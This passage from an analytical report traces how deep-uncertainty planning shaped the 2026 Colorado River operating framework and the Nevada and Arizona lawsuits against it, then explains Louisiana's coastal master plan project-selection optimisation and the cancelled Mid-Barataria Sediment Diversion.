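The analysts compared portfolios without choosing one, as the sponsors had intended. They also did not test many of the measures that a shrinking river would make most urgent. Members of the public had submitted ideas about tribal water and about how the states allocate and manage water. The study team recorded these ideas but did not evaluate them, because they raised significant legal and policy issues. The Upper Basin water bank was the main exception.

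The team treated the rules for operating the two big reservoirs in a similar way. It listed "modified reservoir operations" as an option yielding up to 300,000 acre-feet a year, but included it in none of the four portfolios. Instead, the team ran its model under two assumptions about the rules after 2026, treating them as background conditions alongside the weather, although the federal government and the states would have to write those rules. The results therefore show how often Lake Mead would fall too low under each assumption, but they don't allow a comparison of different ways to share a shortage.

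Every portfolio includes savings of 1 million acre-feet a year from farms and another 1 million from cities and industry. The study does not assign those savings to particular states or irrigation districts.

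## From the Basin Study to the river's operating rules

The 2012 study led to a follow-up by the Bureau of Reclamation and the seven states, called Moving Forward. From 2013, its workgroups looked for ways to save water in cities and on farms, and to protect flows for wildlife and recreation. They could recommend savings but could not require cities or irrigation districts to make them. Binding rules came out of other negotiations. The study clearly influenced how analysts tested the newest of those rules, but there is much less evidence that it shaped the rules' content, and almost none that it kept water in the reservoirs.

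### Drought measures before 2026

From 2007 the Interior Department ran Lake Powell and Lake Mead under interim guidelines that expired in 2026. The reservoirs kept falling, so in 2014 the department, the states and the water users signed a memorandum on pilot drought actions in the Lower Basin. In the Drought Contingency Plans of 2019, parts of which needed an act of Congress, the Lower Basin states agreed to leave more water in Lake Mead as its level dropped. In 2024 the department amended the 2007 guidelines for their remaining years.

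The Interior Department's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026) is the formal Record of Decision for the rules that replaced the measures of 2014, 2019 and 2024. It describes those measures as responses to drought and falling reservoirs, and its account of them does not mention the 2012 study. This is weak evidence that the study did not influence them, because the account is only a few paragraphs long and the documents behind the 2019 and 2024 measures may credit the study. Still, the parties had an obvious reason to act without it, since the reservoirs were visibly falling.

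The Bureau of Reclamation does document a link in method. In an appendix to its draft environmental impact statement of January 2026, it names the 2012 study as an earlier use of deep-uncertainty planning on the river. Between the two, it paid for research that applied the same methods to the yearly operation of the two big reservoirs. The Bureau calls the 2026 draft the first use of these methods in an actual decision about the basin that explicitly covers many resources, including water, fish and electricity.

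### How analysts tested the 2026 alternatives

US law requires a federal agency planning a major action to publish an environmental impact statement that compares the alternatives. The January draft compared five ways of running the reservoirs. One, the Supply Driven alternative, ties the yearly release from Lake Powell to the river's recent flow. In most years the Bureau would release 65 percent of the three-year average natural flow at Lees Ferry, so an average of 12 maf would give a release of 7.8 maf.

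The analysts combined the 400 flow sequences with three assumptions about how full the reservoirs would be at the start, giving 1,200 futures for each alternative. Each future runs from January 2027 to December 2060. They fed the results into other models, including models of water temperature, smallmouth bass and dust. All 1,200 futures have the same water demand, whereas the 2012 study used six demand scenarios. The new analysis could therefore show how dry a river each alternative could withstand, but not how much growth in demand.

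The analysts measured robustness by satisficing, or whether set goals were met. Each goal specified what to measure, a threshold, whether to stay above or below it, and how often. One goal was for Lake Powell to stay above 3,500 feet in 100 percent of months. That is ten feet above the level at which Glen Canyon Dam, which holds back the lake, can no longer generate power. Below that level, water can leave only through outlets that engineers do not trust for prolonged continuous use.

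The Bureau chose this measure because experts could set a suitable goal for each resource, and because it classes every future as a success or a failure, as scenario discovery requires. The Lake Powell goal shows the usual drawback of satisficing, which is that it treats small and large failures alike. An alternative that meets the goal in 407 of the 408 months fails, just as one that leaves the lake too low for twenty years does.

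To find the conditions behind the failures, the analysts used an unusually simple form of the PRIM algorithm. They described each future with 15 statistics about the river's flow, such as the flow in the driest year and the average flow over the driest decade, and let the algorithm use only one statistic at a time. For each statistic, they looked for the dividing value at which about 90 percent of the futures on the safe side met the goal. For example, if 500 futures have a driest decade above a certain flow, and the alternative meets the goal in 450 of them, that flow is the dividing value. The analysts then kept the statistic that best predicted failure, on average, across the alternatives.

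The result is a rule with a single condition, which a water manager can remember and compare with the historical record. Using only one condition sacrifices some accuracy. About one in ten futures that the rule classifies as safe still fails, and the rule cannot describe failures that require two conditions together, such as a long drought followed by one extremely dry year.

The Bureau illustrates the method with the Supply Driven alternative. Under it, Lake Powell is likely to fall below 3,500 feet if the river averages less than 11.9 maf a year over any ten-year period. The worst decade on record, 2012–2021, averaged 11.8. The Bureau concludes that, unless the future is wetter than the recent past, people should expect the lake to fall below 3,500 feet under this alternative.

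A gap of 0.1 maf is less than 1 percent of the flow, and futures this close to a dividing line can succeed or fail, so a repeat of 2012–2021 would put the alternative only at the edge of failure. But the alternative has to get through 34 years, and whether it does depends on the driest decade in that time. Anyone who expects the river to keep drying should expect at least one decade below 11.9 maf.

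The draft contains more than 100 analyses of this kind, covering 17 resources. For many resources, the Bureau did not know what level of performance was good enough, so starting in May 2024 it held three to six meetings on each one with specialists from other agencies and consulting firms. Some resources had never had a numerical goal before.

### The training programme and the web tool

The Bureau also had to teach people to read the results. Between May and November 2023 it gave six webinars for states, tribes, cities, irrigation districts, environmental groups and Mexico. That November it launched a public website, built with the company Virga Labs, where anyone could design rules for releases from Lake Powell and for cuts in the Lower Basin. The site ran the rules through thousands of possible futures and showed how often they met the user's goals and under which conditions they failed.

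By November 2025 the site had 791 registered users, who had created 356 strategies of their own. More than 500 strategies had been entered by the time access ended in March 2026, according to the final environmental impact statement, which the Bureau of Reclamation published that July. These figures show interest in the tool, but not whether users learned anything from it. Its use in designing the alternatives is better evidence of its value. According to the Bureau, the tool played a major part in shaping the cuts and releases in the Maximum Operational Flexibility alternative, which began as a proposal from conservation groups. The National Park Service and the Fish and Wildlife Service used it with the Bureau to set the goals for operating Lake Powell in another alternative, Enhanced Coordination.

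So the analysis influenced which options existed, and it did so for groups with no seat in the negotiations between the states. But the Bureau did not treat use of the website as formal input, and it does not record whether the states' negotiators changed their positions because of anything they saw there.

### How the states' deadlock led to a federal framework

The states spent years in closed meetings. The three Lower Basin states offered new cuts in their own use. The four Upper Basin states offered none, arguing that they already make do with less snowmelt while owing a fixed amount of water to the states downstream. KJZZ's *Arizona water agencies are in court over the Colorado River* (2026) reports that neither side changed its position much and that they repeatedly missed major deadlines.

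The Bureau modelled the proposals that each side submitted in 2024 and early 2025, and concluded that neither offered a proper basis for running the two reservoirs together. During 2025 all seven states considered the idea behind the Supply Driven alternative, without fully agreeing on it. After the draft came out in January 2026, the states' discussions moved away from it. The final statement gives no reason for the change, so it is unclear whether the Bureau's finding about the 11.9 maf decade prompted it.

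The draft had not named a preferred alternative, because the Interior Department wanted to leave room for a deal. The Interior Secretary brought the seven governors together several times, but they did not reach one either. In early June the Bureau announced that it would impose a ten-year plan if the states did not agree (Myskow 2026, *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River*). The Bureau released the final statement on July 31, and the Interior Department issued the Record of Decision and the first set of rules on August 21.

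The Record of Decision does not set rules for the whole ten years. It sets limits, which the department calls "sideboards", and a procedure for writing rules within them:

- Lake Powell may release between 5 and 12 maf a year.
- Cuts to the Lower Basin states may reach 3 maf a year, or 40 percent of their basic 7.5 maf.
- Upper Basin users may save up to 200,000 acre-feet a year, but only voluntarily.
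- Water users may store up to 3 maf of saved water in Lake Powell and 8 maf in Lake Mead.

The department expects to write new rules about every two years. For the rules that follow 2028, the Bureau's sample timetable begins with a review in October 2027. Draft rules would appear in March 2028, the states would have until May to submit an agreed alternative, and the new rules would apply from that August. In 2023 the Bureau intended to adopt rules that would last about twenty years. It shortened the period because the consensus it had expected never came and because the river's future looked so uncertain.

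The cuts for 2027 and 2028 total 1.25 maf a year. Their size and distribution come from a proposal the three Lower Basin states made in May 2026. If those states fail to complete their deal, cuts follow seniority, so the newest water rights lose water first. The Bureau modelled both arrangements, and the table applies the Bureau's percentages to the same total cut. The table leaves out Mexico's assumed share because it is the same under both.

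| State | Yearly cut under the three-state proposal (acre-feet) | Yearly cut by seniority (acre-feet) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arizona | 760,000 | 1,161,000 |
| California | 440,000 | 0 |
| Nevada | 50,000 | 89,000 |

The deal spares Arizona about 400,000 acre-feet a year and Nevada about 39,000, and California gives up all of that water. Robustness analysis did not produce that transfer. The three states bargained over it, and the department built the result into its plan. (The seniority column is a modelling assumption, and the department says that it has not adopted it.)

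Most of the new framework deals with reservoir rules and the sharing of shortages. The sponsors of the 2012 study kept both subjects out of its portfolios, so little of the framework can come from the study. Its pool for saved water in Lake Powell resembles the study's Upper Basin water bank, and it requires extra consultation if Lake Mead looks likely to fall below 1,000 feet, a level the study used as a test of failure. But the department attributes the 1,000-foot figure to its current understanding of the dams, and it doesn't credit the study with either feature in its stated reasons for the framework.

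### Did the robustness rankings move the choice?

None of the five alternatives the analysts had ranked in January became the plan. According to the Record of Decision, the department developed the framework in the spring of 2026, after the draft appeared. The analysts then tested it for the final statement.

The framework was hard to test because it only sets limits, and a simulation requires definite rules. The Bureau therefore made up a set of rules that uses the full range the limits allow, and simulated those. The results for these rules appear beside those of the other alternatives, but the rules the department actually writes every two years could perform better or worse.

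The final statement summarizes the comparison for 2027 to 2036 and groups the futures by the river's average flow over that period. In the driest group, the average is below 10 maf a year. The table lists the framework's largest cut as 3.6 maf instead of 3 maf because that figure includes an assumed share for Mexico.

| Alternative | Largest yearly cut, maf | Months with Lake Powell above 3,500 feet, driest futures |
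| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 4.0 | 87% |
| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 | 72% |
| Adopted framework (stand-in) | 3.6 | 62% |
| Supply Driven | 2.1 | 35% |
| Basic Coordination | 1.48 | 20% |
| No Action | 0.6 | 50% or less |

The department would have chosen Maximum Operational Flexibility if its only aim had been to protect Lake Powell in the driest futures. The alternatives rank differently for Lake Mead, which in those futures drops below 975 feet in 49 percent of months under the stand-in, 56 percent under Maximum Operational Flexibility and 59 percent under Enhanced Coordination. The case for the framework is clearer in somewhat wetter futures, in which the river averages 11 to 12 maf a year, as it did in its worst recorded decade. In those futures the stand-in protects both lakes about as well as the most protective alternatives, with average cuts about as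 small as those of the Supply Driven alternative.

This is a respectable case for the framework, and the Bureau makes it when it compares the alternatives, but it isn't based on the robustness rankings. The figures are shares of months within each group of futures over ten years, whereas the rankings use the share of all futures that meet a goal over 34 years.

The Bureau explains its choice in a separate passage of the final statement. It argues that emergency measures since 2021 have shown a need for flexibility, that water users also need predictability, and that the framework leaves room for a later agreement between the states. It also appeals to the analysis, saying that the framework balances the trade-offs and "achieves more robust performance than previous operations". Previous operations had nearly emptied the reservoirs, so outperforming them is a weak test, and it does not show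 that the framework outperforms the other alternatives. The Bureau does not cite the framework's rank on any goal in this passage.

In the Record of Decision, the Interior Department similarly says it based its decision on the drought, the record-low reservoirs, the weakness of the old guidelines, the failure of the talks and the need to have rules in place by October 1. It calls the old guidelines "not robust enough", but draws that judgement from experience since 2007 rather than from simulations. It then repeats the Bureau's conclusion that the framework balances the trade-offs. A later part of the document describes the deep-uncertainty method as the way the Bureau estimated environmental effects.

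The published reasons therefore neither show nor rule out that the robustness rankings influenced the choice. The framework's designers already had the January results, and they included the very low releases when Lake Powell is low and the very large downstream cuts that had protected the reservoirs in the simulations. They may have learned to do this from the analysis or from the spring of 2026, when the department cut the year's release from Lake Powell by about 1.5 maf, to 6 maf, to keep the lake from falling too far. Notes or early drafts from those months could show whether the rankings had any influence.

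The analysis had a firmer effect on the framework's legal limits. The Bureau says that modelling the full range provides the environmental compliance for later decisions within it. Before each new set of rules, officials will check whether the likely effects fall within the range already studied, and they will need a new environmental analysis if the rules go outside it. The breadth of the simulations therefore gave the Interior Secretary wide discretion. The choice within that range will depend on the state of the reservoirs and what the states can agree on. Whether that is sensible adaptation or mere postponement is open to dispute.

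### The lawsuits

Nevada sued in the federal district court in Nevada on August 24, three days after the decision. Riquelmy reports in *Nevada files suit over Colorado River plan* that the state considers the plan arbitrary and argues that it violates environmental law, administrative law and the body of law that governs the river. The state wants the court to throw out both the plan and the environmental impact statement.

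Its best-known figure is the possible loss of 213,556 acre-feet a year out of Nevada's 300,000, also reported in Heath (2026), *Nevada sues Interior over cuts to 'already meager' Colorado River water allocation*. That is almost exactly Nevada's modelled share, 5.93 percent, of the largest cut in the simulations, 3.6 maf. The department insists that it has not adopted the modelled shares. Grist's *Nevada preached peace on the Colorado River* cites experts who call the figure Nevada's interpretation of a worst case, which would occur only if reservoirs fell and there were no deal with Arizona and California. Nevada can reply that the framework permits a cut of that size for ten years, whereas the states had agreed to share cuts for only two.

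In its suit, Nevada complains that the department studied the effects on farming and river recreation but left out the effect of deep cuts on southern Nevada's $180 billion economy, according to KUNC's *Nevada sues federal government over Lower Basin water cuts* (2026). If Nevada is right, more than 100 robustness and vulnerability analyses left out the result that matters most to the state. Running more flow sequences would not have helped, because the department wasn't measuring that effect. In press accounts of the suit, Nevada's objections concern the law, the missing economic effects and a rejected proposal from the Lower Basin states, not the 1,200 futures.

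Arizona announced on October 16 that it had filed a motion to join the case (KSL, *Arizona joins Colorado River fight in federal court*, 2026). The agency that runs the canal to Phoenix and Tucson followed less than two weeks later. Arizona adds the complaint that the department is not holding the Upper Basin to its obligations under the 1922 compact. The federal government asked for more time, and its response is due by December 10, 2026, according to Cowboy State Daily. The same outlet quotes a senior lawyer for Wyoming who thinks only the US Supreme Court can properly decide what the compact requires. The Upper Basin states have not decided whether to join the case.

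### The unfinished deal in the Lower Basin

The three-state deal that would soften the cuts is not final either. California promised 440,000 acre-feet a year before its water agencies had agreed on who would give it up. The Metropolitan Water District, which supplies about 19 million people around Los Angeles and San Diego, had planned to provide half and pay farm districts to provide the rest, but the districts have not accepted its offer. In KUNC's *This Colorado River plan would ease Arizona water cutbacks* (2026), a Metropolitan manager said the state's river board "got ahead of its contractors".

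In late November the three states sent the federal government a draft that still includes the full 440,000 acre-feet. The Imperial Irrigation District, the largest user of the river's water, is not part of the deal, so Metropolitan may have to cover most or all of that amount, which its board has not approved. Arizona's legislature must also vote on the deal, which is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, according to KJZZ's *Arizona moves toward finalizing Colorado River agreement, but uncertainty in California remains* (2026).

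Fourteen years after the 2012 Basin Study, the river's users have settled how much water California should save but not which farms or cities will use less. The study left the same gap in its farm savings.

### What happened to the reservoirs

When the Interior Department signed its decision in August 2026, Lake Powell and Lake Mead together held 12.5 million acre-feet, the least since the government began filling Lake Powell in 1963. Lake Mead fell to its lowest level since the 1930s on October 22, and Lake Powell was a quarter full on November 1, according to HPPR's *Antiquated dams are compounding the Colorado River crisis* (2026).

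These levels show that neither the study nor the measures of 2014, 2019 and 2024 stopped the decline. They do not show that the 2012 analysis was wrong, since it had warned of this outcome if the river dried and the basin did too little. Without the measures, the lakes would probably be lower still.

Some of the water left in the reservoirs is there because the federal government paid farm districts and cities large sums to cut demand and improve efficiency. Federal money has driven most of this conservation in recent years, but that support depends on who holds office. KJZZ's *Spending on Colorado River water conservation down by 70% under Trump administration* (2026) describes a comparison by two research groups, which found that funding across five major programmes fell from $675 million in the 18 months before the change of president to $200 million in the 18 months after. Much of the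 drop came from cancelling contracts that farmers, ranchers and small businesses had already signed.

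## How Louisiana's coastal master plan chooses projects

On the Colorado, analysts tested reservoir rules and left the choice to the Interior Department and the states. Louisiana's Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority (CPRA) uses its analysis to draw up a list of levees, marshes and other projects, and the state legislature votes on the list. The analysis centres on an optimisation, a calculation of which projects would gain the most land and prevent the most flood damage within a fixed budget. CPRA repeats this calculation for two or three sets of assumptions about the future, whereas the Bureau of Reclamation tested each of its 2026 alternatives for the Colorado in 1,200 futures.

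### The law, the votes and the money

According to CPRA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Annual Plan* (2026), Act 8 of 2005, passed after Hurricane Katrina, created CPRA's board and required the state to combine hurricane protection, such as levees, with coastal restoration, such as rebuilding marsh. The board's chairman signed CPRA's *2023 Coastal Master Plan* (2023) as the governor's executive assistant for coastal activities, so the plan has a sponsor close to the governor.

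CPRA has to write a master plan, which covers the next fifty years, and an annual plan, which sets out expected revenue and the projects for the next three years. In 2017 the law required an update to the master plan every five years, according to the press release *Louisiana Releases Draft 2017 Coastal Master Plan*. The interval is now six years.

CPRA's *New Project Development Process for Louisiana's 2029 Coastal Master Plan* (2025) explains that inclusion in the master plan makes a project eligible for a programme that funds design, permits and construction. Inclusion doesn't itself provide any money. Spending goes through the annual plan, which needs its own votes. In March 2026 the board unanimously approved a plan worth $1.54 billion, and both houses of the legislature adopted it unanimously in April (CPRA, 2026). In *Louisiana's Coastal Program at a Crossroads* (2026), Charles Sutcliffe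 of the Restore the Mississippi River Delta coalition describes the annual plan as part statement of priorities, part legal procedure for spending money and part public relations campaign. The unanimous votes show broad support and suggest that the contested choices come earlier.

The most important funding comes from the settlement over the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. A 2017 campaign release, *Leading Businesses Call on Louisiana Legislature to Pass the Coastal Master Plan*, forecast that it would pay for key projects over 15 years. CPRA does not control this money alone, because a group of state and federal trustees approves the projects and their budgets. When CPRA dropped the Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion in 2025, the unspent money stayed available for restoration in Louisiana, but the trustees must approve its next use, according to CPRA's *State, Louisiana Trustee Implementation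 Group Announce Termination of Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion Funding* (2025).

Other funding sources have their own goals and rules, so the order of construction depends partly on which money arrives first. CPRA therefore optimises each edition of the plan for a notional $50 billion budget, even after it has built or funded some of the earlier projects. Restore the Mississippi River Delta says the legislature chose fifty years and $50 billion, a figure that no model produced, as an ambitious but attainable goal.

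### From a project idea to acres and dollars

Anyone can propose a project. For the 2023 plan, CPRA's modellers evaluated 123 restoration projects and 18 structural ones such as levees and floodgates, along with "nonstructural" measures such as raising houses. Groves, Panis and Wilson (2021), in *Planning Tool Approach*, describe how three linked models turned each proposal into numbers:

1. The Integrated Compartment Model simulates water, salt, vegetation and land along the coast for fifty years.
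2. ADCIRC+SWAN takes the resulting landscape and calculates the surge and waves from a large set of simulated storms.
3. The Coastal Louisiana Risk Assessment model (CLARA) works out how deep the floods would be behind and outside the levees, and what damage they would do.

CLARA's main output is expected annual damage, the average yearly loss with storms weighted by their probability. For example, a flood that would cost $10 billion and has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year adds $100 million to expected annual damage. CPRA assigns probabilities to storms and treats only slower changes, such as sea-level rise, as deeply uncertain.

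The modellers first simulate a "future without action", in which the state adds no further projects, then run the simulation again with one project added. They take the difference between the two runs as that project's effect. If a marsh takes two years to design and six to build, they add it to the simulated landscape at the start of year 9.

The baseline goes out of date quickly. The model runs for the 2023 plan start from the 2018 landscape, so they still include land that Hurricanes Laura, Delta and Ida later destroyed. They also include some projects that CPRA expected to be built soon but have since stalled or changed, according to CPRA's *2029 Coastal Master Plan New Project Development Deep Dive* (2026). If the state cancels one of these projects, the baseline still includes the land the project would have built.

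### The selection problem in symbols

The planning tool, which RAND developed with CPRA for the 2012 plan, takes these effects and solves a yes-or-no problem for every project. Let x be 1 if the state builds project p and 0 if it does not. For restoration projects, in simplified form, the tool finds the choices that:

maximise Σ x(p) · L(p)

subject to

Σ x(p) · C(p) ≤ B

Σ x(p) · S(p, k) ≤ V(k), for every sediment source k

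Here L is the land a project builds or keeps, averaged over fifty years; C is the project's cost; and B is the restoration budget. S is the sediment the project needs from source k, and V is the amount that source can supply. A constraint of the same form can limit the river water used for diversions to the amount available. For flood protection, the tool maximises the sum of the projects' reductions in expected annual damage, subject to a separate budget.

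CPRA weighs acres of marsh against flood damage when it divides the money between the two budgets, which it has done roughly equally since 2012. Because the budgets are separate, the optimisation does not have to make this trade-off. The split is a value judgement that the optimisation cannot test.

CPRA can add further constraints that prevent the tool from choosing two incompatible projects, require a minimum result for an outcome such as shrimp habitat, or force the tool to include or exclude a particular project. The last option lets officials override the ranking, although the team records each such instruction with the run.

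The tool also adds up the effects of projects as if each worked alone, although two marshes might shelter each other or two diversions might weaken each other. Groves, Sharon and Knopman (2012), in *Planning Tool to Support Louisiana's Decisionmaking on Coastal Protection and Restoration*, warned that combinations could have consequences the tool misses. CPRA reduces this problem by running all the projects in the final package together through the full models. For the 2023 plan, it also intended to add the restoration projects chosen for the first twenty years to the simulated landscape before evaluating the candidates for years 21 to 50.

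### Three projects and $100 million

Suppose, with invented figures, that the restoration budget is $100 million and there are three candidate projects. "Land" is each project's average gain in land over fifty years.

| Project | Cost | Sediment (million cubic yards) | Land if the sea rises slowly (acres) | Land if the sea rises fast (acres) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $60m | 6 | 1,400 | 0 |
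| B | $40m | 3 | 800 | 600 |
| C | $50m | 4 | 700 | 500 |

The budget allows A with B or B with C, but not A with C. If the sea rises slowly, A and B gain 2,200 acres and B and C only 1,500, so the tool picks A and B. If the sea rises fast, A ends up under water, and the tool picks B and C, which gain 1,100 acres, compared with 600 for A and B. If the only sediment source held 8 million cubic yards, A and B together would need more than that, and the tool would pick B and C in both cases.

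With enough sediment, the two scenarios give different lists, and someone has to choose between them. In 2012 and 2017 this choice was an "ad hoc process", according to the 2021 report by Groves and colleagues. For 2023 they devised a rule that first keeps any project on both lists. Here that is B, which leaves $60 million unspent. The analysts then raise the budget in both scenarios until the shared projects use up the original budget. At $150 million, the slow scenario's list includes all three projects, while the fast scenario's list still excludes A. The shared projects are now B and C. They cost $90 million, which fits the original budget, so they become the plan.

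When the team tried the rule on 2017 data, a water-management project in central Terrebonne was only on the harsher scenario's list at the three lowest budgets. Once the first-period budget reached $17.5 billion, the project was on both scenarios' lists, so it entered the robust plan.

The rule is cautious. B and C fall 700 acres short of the best plan if the sea rises slowly, whereas A and B fall only 500 acres short if it rises fast, so a planner using minimax regret would choose A and B. A planner who wanted at least 1,000 acres in either case would choose B and C. The 2023 rule is closer to the second approach, because it can exclude a project that does very well in one scenario if it does badly in the other. That makes sense for public money that must produce some land whatever happens, but the state may give up a lot of land if the milder scenario occurs.

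### What changed between the editions

All three model-based plans had a budget of $50 billion over fifty years. Their methods differed more.

| | 2012 | 2017 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Environmental scenarios | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Choice between scenarios | Case by case | Case by case | Projects that suit both |
| Benefits counted | Near-term and long-term | Near-term and long-term | Every year |
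| Construction periods | 3 | 3 | 2 |

In 2017 the team measured the benefits of restoration projects only in years 20 and 50, so a project's ranking could depend on whether its benefits happened to peak near one of those dates. The team therefore started counting benefits every year. But averaging over all fifty years could favour marshes that vanish before the end, so the team added a requirement for land in years 41 to 50.

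The plan also changed how it measured flood damage. Measuring expected damage in dollars favours a levee around a few expensive houses over one around many cheap ones. *Planning Tool Methods and Results* (Wilson, Panis and colleagues, 2023) confirms that the final 2023 analysis included a measure meant to make the selection fairer. The method report says this measure weights damage by the number of buildings instead of their value.

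The analysts built the two 2023 scenarios from a list of six variables: sea-level rise, subsidence (the sinking of the land), rainfall, evaporation, and the frequency and intensity of storms. In the version set out in 2021, the differences were these:

| | Lower scenario | Higher scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sea-level rise over 50 years | 0.5 m | 0.77 m |
| Sinking of shallow soils | First quartile of estimates | Median of estimates |
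| Increase in storm intensity | 5% | 10% |
| Rainfall, evaporation and tributary flows | Middle climate projection | Same |

The forecasts became bleaker over the years. In 2012, RAND's analysts found that under moderate assumptions, the plan would stop the loss of coastal land by 2040 and the coast would then grow. Under their less optimistic assumptions, the loss would continue, but significantly more slowly.

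The 2017 analysis put expected flood damage at $2.7 billion a year. Without the plan, that would rise by year 50 to $12 billion in the medium scenario and $19 billion in the high one. The draft plan would cut those amounts by 69 percent and 61 percent, to roughly $3.7 billion and $7.4 billion. Louisiana would therefore face more flood damage than it did in 2017, even after spending all $50 billion.

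The draft 2023 plan would prevent the loss of 310 square miles (about 800 square kilometres) of land, according to Mondaq's *2023 master plan brings updates to coastal research and projects*. Without action, the coast would lose 1,100 square miles and suffer more than $15 billion a year in storm-surge damage. CPRA's *Louisiana's Comprehensive Master Plan for a Sustainable Coast* (2023) puts the loss without action at 3,000 square miles in the higher scenario. The plan would therefore save between about a tenth and just over a quarter of the land at risk. The draft had 73 projects and the approved version had 77, according to Ionescu's *Louisiana Approves Coastal Restoration Master Plan*.

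Some of the difference between editions comes from better models and new sea-level assumptions, so these figures do not show that the plans got worse. CPRA no longer suggests that the state can win back what it has lost, and one of the principles in its *Our Plan* is that Louisiana cannot "even retain the coast of today".

### Robust decision making or repeated optimisation?

Analysts using robust decision making (RDM) start from a proposed strategy, whereas CPRA's start from an assumed future and work out which projects are best in it. In their 2021 report, Groves and colleagues, two of whom were then RAND researchers, describe the tool as combining elements of RDM with an older method for weighing several goals at once.

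The optimisation mostly determines which projects are chosen. Two scenarios are too few for scenario discovery, which needs enough failures to form a pattern. In the 2023 pair, sea-level rise, subsidence and storm intensity also all get worse together, so comparing the two scenarios cannot show which of these factors makes a project fail. The analysts planned separate checks for weak levees, cost overruns and errors in the land model. These show whether the chosen projects change when one assumption does, but they don't cover the wide range of combinations that an RDM study would. In 2012, RAND's own team recommended more analysis to ensure that the sequence of projects was robust to a wide range of futures.

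CPRA can reasonably defend using only two scenarios. The Bureau of Reclamation had to simulate five alternatives in 2026, but CPRA starts with 141 restoration and structural projects and needs the effect of each one. Two scenarios require 282 project evaluations, and 400 would require 56,400, with landscape and storm models that cover the whole coast. It would take less computation to select projects using two scenarios and then test only the finished plan in many more. Those tests would show the conditions in which the plan fails, which is the part of RDM that CPRA's method most lacks.

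By law, projects that the state has not yet built must compete again in the next edition of the plan, against new proposals and with newer data. This provides some of the robustness that the selection method lacks. It lets CPRA correct a bad forecast about a marsh planned for 2045, but not about a levee it has already finished. CPRA also reviews the plan on a fixed schedule, so a sudden change in the coast does not by itself trigger a review. The 2021 report acknowledges in a footnote that a strategy designed to adapt to future conditions would probably be more robust.

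The 2012 and 2017 plans are best described as optimisation repeated for a few scenarios, followed by discussion. The 2023 rule adds a real but narrow test of robustness. RDM also helped the discussion, because the tool let CPRA and its advisers compare many packages of projects and see what they would have to give up to pursue each goal. For the 2012 plan, RAND's team prepared packages for budgets from $20 billion to $100 billion.

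### What the state has paid for and built

Between the 2007 plan and 2021, CPRA secured over $20 billion for the planning, design and construction of hundreds of projects, though not all of that money had gone into completed projects. Still, the programme moved quickly enough that analysts took projects off the candidate list between 2012 and 2017 because the state had built them or funded their construction.

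Dredging Today's *Louisiana Legislature passes CPRA's historic $1.98B FY 2026 Annual Plan* calls the $1.98 billion plan for fiscal year 2026 the largest in the programme's history. The plan for fiscal year 2027 totals $1.54 billion and has 143 projects, with 70 in construction, 65 in design and 8 in planning, according to Biz New Orleans' *CPRA Approves $1.54B Coastal Plan*. Both totals exceed the $1 billion a year that the master plan assumes, although inflation since 2010 accounts for part of the excess.

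The 2027 plan includes 18 dredging projects that CPRA expects to create more than 11,700 acres of land, or about 18 square miles. The coast lost an average of about 22 square miles a year from 1932 to 2016, so they would replace a little less than one average year's loss. One of the next candidates is a $101 million marsh project on the New Orleans land bridge, a shrinking strip between Lake Pontchartrain and the Gulf. The project has been an "on-again, off-again effort" (Baurick, 2026, *A shrinking strip of New Orleans marsh helps protect 1.5 million people*), but work could start in 2027.

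This record is much stronger than that of the Colorado study, whose portfolios nobody had to build, but it does not show that the planning tool picked the right projects. Testing that would require comparing the land and flood protection that finished projects delivered with what the models had predicted.

### The 2029 edition

CPRA is now preparing the fifth master plan. *2029 Coastal Master Plan Update* (Lezina and Freer, 2026), presented to the board in August, reports that the first call for ideas, from July to October 2025, brought 200 submissions. By August, modelling of the future without action had also begun. It uses the coast as it was at the end of 2024, so it includes the damage from the hurricanes that the 2023 runs left out.

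The new plan again uses two scenarios, with sea-level rise of 1.28 feet and 2.66 feet between 2020 and 2080. These are further apart than the two rates in the 2023 plan. In the briefing, the scenarios differ only in sea level. Both assume the same subsidence, the same rainfall and a 5 percent increase in storm intensity. Analysts can therefore attribute any difference in results to sea level, but they will learn less about whether a project can withstand faster subsidence or stronger storms.

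CPRA expected its simulations of flood damage in a future without action to be finished in early 2027, and it expected to simulate the candidate projects after that. A second call for ideas runs from October 30, 2026 to January 31, 2027, according to CPRA's *Resources Links*. Public hearings on a draft will follow before the final plan in 2029.

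## Why the Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion was cancelled

In July 2025 CPRA cancelled the Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion, the most expensive restoration project in its master plan, after spending about $618.5 million on it. The diversion would have sent part of the Mississippi River into the shrinking marshes southwest of New Orleans. When the state broke ground in August 2023, it already knew that the estimated cost had doubled since 2016 and that the project would badly hurt oyster growers and shrimpers. The main change after that was a new governor, who opposed the project.

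### What the diversion would have built

Levees stop the Mississippi from spilling into the Barataria Basin, so the river no longer replaces the land that sinks or washes away there. Since 1932 the basin has lost more than 430 of its almost 1,500 square miles of land, according to WWNO (2022). CPRA planned to cut a gated channel about two miles long through the west bank and let sediment into the basin when the river ran high.

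According to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' summary of the federal environmental impact statement, *Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion EIS Executive Summary*, operators would open the gates fully once the river carried more than 450,000 cubic feet per second (cfs). About 25,000 cfs would pass through the channel at that point, rising to 75,000 cfs when the river reached 1 million cfs. At other times, a flow of up to 5,000 cfs would sustain the new marsh. The water would carry 5 to 7 million tons of sediment into the basin each year, dropping the sand near the outlet and the finer mud farther away, until a new delta formed.

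Press reports give very different figures for the land this would build, partly because they refer to different years.

| Projection | Acres | Square miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corps, gain in the basin by 2050 | 17,300 | 27.0 |
| Corps, gain in the basin by 2070 | 13,400 | 20.9 |
| Corps, gain by 2070 minus losses at the river's mouth | about 10,400 | about 16 |
| Engineering models, gain in the basin at year 50 | 4,700–8,000 | 7–12.5 |

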